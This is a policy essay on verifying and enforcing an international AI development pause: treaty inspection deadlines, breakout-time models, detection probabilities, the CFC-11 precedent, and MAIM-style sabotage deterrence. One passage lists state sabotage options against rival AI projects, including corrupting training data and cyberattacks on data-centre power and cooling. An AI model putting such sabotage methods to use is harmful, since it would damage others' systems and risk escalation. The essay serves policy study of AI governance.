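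The MIRI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for responding to suspected cheating. The accused country would have to acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. An accuser unsatisfied with the answer could ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The accused country would then have 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, because a lorry can remove many chips. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

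If all went smoothly, inspectors could enter a site about a week after the first question. But the council has to approve every inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI treaty would do better to copy that rule.

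If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. A country that accepts the extra monitoring and hands over the chips could be back in compliance within weeks, although other countries would still worry about what its researchers had learned.

### How breakout time sets the deadline

Once a party starts cheating, the others have to notice, agree on what they have found and act before its breakout time runs out and it gains a decisive result. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead if

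detection time + response time < catch-up time

If the follower starts a secret project at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because 81% of its earlier progress came from the leader's ideas, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. The same project would therefore need only 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause. An inspection system that takes ten months to expose cheating would detect the first project before the follower caught up, but not the one started a year later.

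Gan also calculates how much monitoring the countries would pay for. In the main example, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race, so cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

The 32% chance is close to the 34% in the first example of the cheating model, though both figures come from invented payoffs. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%, and monitoring costs more. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under the agreement than in a race, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring.

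| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 in month 19, and the agreement stops being worthwhile although nobody has cheated. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it would never start if monitoring cost twice as much. Joint safety research that both sides can check makes cooperation more valuable, which extends the agreement to about 25 months.

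A 32% chance of detection deters a government that weighs the risks as assumed in the model, but a reckless one that cheats anyway would still escape detection 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, a burden more than three times as large as the whole gain from the agreement. The model may exaggerate the danger, though. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to the final milestone once the leader restarts, so twelve months is the breakout time only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm. The model also suggests that limiting new chips would keep the catch-up time from shrinking so fast, and both Plan A and MIRI's treaty could use this remedy.

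### False alarms and missed violations

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways to misjudge a rival. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is making rapid progress in AI, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new model design that needs few chips, and so fail to respond. Unless its evidence improves, a government can make one of these errors less common only by making the other more common.

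Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is cheating. A sensitive alarm goes off for 80% of cheats but also for 20% of honest countries. When it sounds, the chance that the rival is really cheating is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A stricter alarm that wrongly flags 5% of honest countries is right 53% of the time when it flags a country, but it catches only half of the cheats.

Which alarm is better depends on what the government does next. Acting makes sense if the chance of cheating is greater than

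cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + benefit of acting rightly)

If stopping a real violation does 50 units of good and a needless inspection does 1 unit of harm, an inspection is justified at a 2% probability of a violation. If a needless missile strike does 100 units of harm, a strike requires 67%. Governments should therefore inspect on weak evidence and use force only on much stronger evidence. A refusal to admit inspectors is limited evidence of cheating, because honest governments with military secrets may refuse too. If 90% of cheats and 30% of these honest governments would refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 31% to 57%, which is still too low to justify a strike. The most dangerous effect of a short breakout time may be that it makes it harder to wait for better evidence.

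### The CFC-11 case

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best example of a successful warning about cheating. Manufacturers once used a gas called CFC-11 to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Governments agreed to end production worldwide by 2010 and had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall steadily.

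Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues noticed that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half after 2012. Changes in the atmosphere or faster leaks from old buildings might have explained the slowdown, but the difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which suggested new emissions in the north. At a station in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. In May 2018 the team reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, probably because of new production in eastern Asia.

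Remote stations could not identify the country the gas came from. A second team, whose members describe their work in Dialogue Earth, used stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to China to record a spike when the wind blows from there. The team combined the spikes with weather models to work out where the air had picked up the gas. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, while global emissions rose by between 11,000 and 17,000 tonnes. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* adds that emissions of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11 were also high there, which suggested that factories in the region were producing the gas and not just using up old stocks.

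Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had contacted Chinese foam makers, and eighteen companies told its investigators that they used CFC-11. The Chinese government cracked down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case*. Emissions fell soon after the 2018 announcement, before the second team published its results, according to NRDC's *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)*. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year, less than before the cheating began. EIA's *Major Climate Win* (2021) reports that China accounted for 60% of the global decline. The other parties to the treaty did not need to impose sanctions.

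Even in this successful case, the cheating had gone on for about six years before anyone announced it, and nobody has located the rest of the new emissions. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* explains that uncertainty about leaks from old equipment still limits estimates of how much was illegal. "I think we got lucky this time," Montzka told Science News, since many parts of Africa and South America have no monitoring stations that could have traced the gas. The University of Bristol reports that governments are now extending the network. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that eastern China was still emitting 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another controlled chemical. The treaty permits its use as a raw material for other chemicals, so the measurement alone does not prove a violation.

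CFC-11 has no natural source, stays in the air for decades and drifts across borders, so scientists in South Korea could measure Chinese emissions without asking permission, and anyone who doubted them could repeat the work. A secret AI training run leaves nothing that outsiders could sample in this way. The nearest equivalent is the finished model, if its owner uses it where others can see what it can do, but by then the cheating has already succeeded.

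The politics of an AI violation would also be different. The Chinese government could close some chemical and foam businesses without losing much. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, contrasts the CFC market, worth about $10 billion at the time of the treaty, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. A market's size and a company's share value measure different things, but the stakes in AI are clearly much higher. If a government runs the secret AI project itself, the other parties can't rely on that government to shut the project down once it is exposed.

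### Help or punishment?

In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most countries that break treaties do not set out to cheat. Usually the treaty's wording is vague, the government lacks money or control over its own companies, or it needs more time than the treaty allows. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so governments rarely agree to use them. Chayes and Chayes recommended asking the country for an explanation, clarifying the rule and offering help.

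George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that this works for treaties that require little of countries. The more a treaty makes countries give up, the more they can gain by cheating, and the larger the punishment has to be.

Both sides can cite the CFC-11 case as support. China restored compliance without being punished, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but compliance was cheap because foam makers had substitutes. Neither theory alone explains an earlier case. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss its deadline for ending CFC production. They restricted its CFC exports, while foreign donors paid to close the factories, and production stopped by the end of 2000.

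An AI agreement would need to respond to some violations with help and to others with punishment. If a university runs an unapproved experiment that its government didn't know about, the government may need better records and more inspectors. A government that builds a secret frontier cluster already has plenty of skill and money, and assistance won't change its mind. Other countries can't tell at first which kind of violation they face. They could offer help and set a deadline, since an honest government loses little by accepting.

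| Response | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | Violations that the government did not intend | A deliberate cheat can accept it and carry on |
| Suspension of benefits | Countries that depend on shared computing or research | Little effect on a country with its own |
| Chip export controls | Slowing a project's future growth | Chips already in the country keep running |
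| Sanctions | Putting a price on a proven violation | Slow, and costly for those who impose them |
| Sabotage | Gaining time without open war | May fail, hit the wrong target or bring retaliation |
| Force | Destroying a known site | Could start a war, and cannot reach unknown sites |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries whose AI rules an international agency has certified could import advanced chips, so a violator would lose its chip supply along with its certificate. This would be a serious threat to most countries but a weak one to China, which makes its own chips and has already lost access to Nvidia's most powerful ones. The United States would have to resume those sales before it could threaten to stop them. An export ban also could not stop a 58-day training run on 5,000 chips already in place.

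### The MIRI treaty's last resort

Most arms treaties don't mention the use of force against violators. Scher and colleagues explicitly include it in their proposed agreement because they think a clear threat deters better. If there is credible evidence that any country is building superintelligence or is about to, a member may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members would first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

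The treaty requires these attacks to be proportionate and to spare civilians where practical, and it forbids using them to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The Executive Council then reviews the attack, and members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while missiles are landing on its data centres. The review also comes after the damage. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. They also base the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack, however dangerous it may be.

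A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards it would still be subject to Protective Actions. A government that leaves because it wants to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

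Countries that never join pose another problem, because members could move forbidden research there, skilled researchers could follow, and companies free of the rules could undercut those bound by them. MIRI proposes that the coalition offer these countries access to its computers for approved work, give them technical help and pay part of the monitoring costs. Members would deny advanced chips and chip-making machines to countries that still refused, and would ban imports of their AI services. Members' citizens could not fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere. MIRI expects the chips outside the coalition to wear out or become obsolete.

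This could work well against a country with few chips and no chip factories. MIRI considers it vital that the countries with very large numbers of chips join. If China stayed out, the plan would mean trying to contain a nuclear power with its own chip industry.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect threats of sabotage to restrain AI development even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country that builds superintelligence could dominate all others if it keeps control of it, and would endanger everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and knowing this may deter a country from trying to build it. They call the result Mutual Assured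 AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation of the AI powers.

The threat is credible, they say, because large data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long. Attacks could start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data so that the finished model performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems would come next, then missiles, and finally wider hostilities. To limit escalation, countries would explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and not fortify them. Inspections would let countries avoid attacking data centres that only serve customers.

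Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warn that a country with poor intelligence could attack too early. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a country from continuing its project, since it would lose the project by stopping anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a race to superintelligence would bring these dangers anyway, and that an agreed series of steps makes them less likely to end in war. They add that the threat could slow a determined rival by making it spend money on defences. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects an unregulated race to stay peaceful, but it is less persuasive if the alternative is a treaty that lets inspectors look before anyone attacks.

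Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also raise the problem of attribution in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened, but a government may not know who sabotaged its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it doesn't need to know, because a country that expects sabotage from any source has less reason to start. That may be true of deterrence, but sabotage could still lead to escalation. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attacker. A country whose runs keep failing might blame a faulty chip, or it might punish the wrong rival.

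Hidden projects are the hardest problem. Arnold notes that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials, even though DeepSeek was not hiding. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also finds a circular argument, since countries are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The main red line, AI that does AI research entirely by itself, comes very late, and if superintelligence follows within weeks, nobody will have time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most forecasts put that gap at months or years, and that greater openness would allow earlier red lines.

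Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* adds that missiles may become the only threat left if computer security improves. Barnett and Scher think such a standoff might arise by default but are very unsure how stable it would be.

MIRI and the supporters of MAIM both accept force as a last resort, but differ mainly about where to draw the line. MIRI would draw it at chip factories and large clusters, which others can monitor. This would give up much of the AI progress that MAIM is meant to allow. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), researchers at RAND, suggest relying less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, which could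 reduce the pressure to strike first.

### How suspicion alone can end an agreement

Two countries that are both keeping a pause on AI development can still end up in a race if they come to suspect each other of cheating. Suppose American officials are 90% sure that China is keeping the pause. They then see three pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if China is cheating as if it is complying.

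| What American officials learn | Chance they give that China is honest |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% |
| A military site is using unexplained power | 75% |
| China won't let inspectors in | 50% |
| China is fortifying data centres and keeping its training teams together | 25% |

In the game from *Against racing to AGI* described earlier, a country should keep to a pause only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. By that rule, the United States would restart development after the third sign of cheating. If it regarded losing the race as a disaster and needed to be 85% sure that its rival would keep to the pause, it would restart after the first sign.

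Yet China may have been honest all along. It may have kept inspectors out because the site was military, and fortified its data centres because it saw the Americans getting ready to restart. The third sign would then be partly a response to American behaviour and should have counted for less, but analysts can't easily tell whether a rival is acting out of fear or ambition. Once the United States restarts, China will feel that its precautions were justified. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, and say this could undermine the whole agreement.

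The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows what can happen when nobody can settle a dispute. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and Russia denied it and made its own accusations. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch container, but American diplomats stayed away because a display could not prove the missile's range. The United States left the treaty that August. America's allies accepted its evidence, so the accusation rested on more than suspicion, but inspectors with a right to examine the missile could have given both governments another way to resolve the dispute.

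Renewing a pause for six months at a time could help, because a government that suspects cheating could wait for the next renewal instead of withdrawing, and negotiators could tighten the monitoring as catch-up times shrink. A treaty would need at least an annual review, since the detection standard in Gan's example is out of date within a year. However, every renewal date gives both sides a reason to prepare for a restart, as the Soviet Union secretly did before it ended the nuclear test moratorium in 1961.

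Graded responses would keep governments from going straight from suspecting cheating to fully restarting AI development. An unexplained power reading could prompt a question, and an unsatisfactory answer could lead to an inspection. If the country refused the inspection, its declared sites could face extra monitoring. Countries would agree on these steps in advance so that no country mistakes an ordinary inquiry for a sign that another is preparing to leave the agreement.

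Countries could also agree on how to restart development. In Gan's game, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so the threat to restart is believable. But Gan assumes that every finding is true. If a finding were false, an automatic right to a full restart could start a race. A safer rule would limit the restart to the amount of computing power the other side appears to have hidden, and would require independent experts to check the evidence first, within a few days. That check would also make it harder for a government to invent a suspicion as an excuse to leave the agreement. Before restarting, the country would have to announce what it was going to train and what would make it stop again. The MIRI treaty already requires a similar statement from a country that attacks a data centre.
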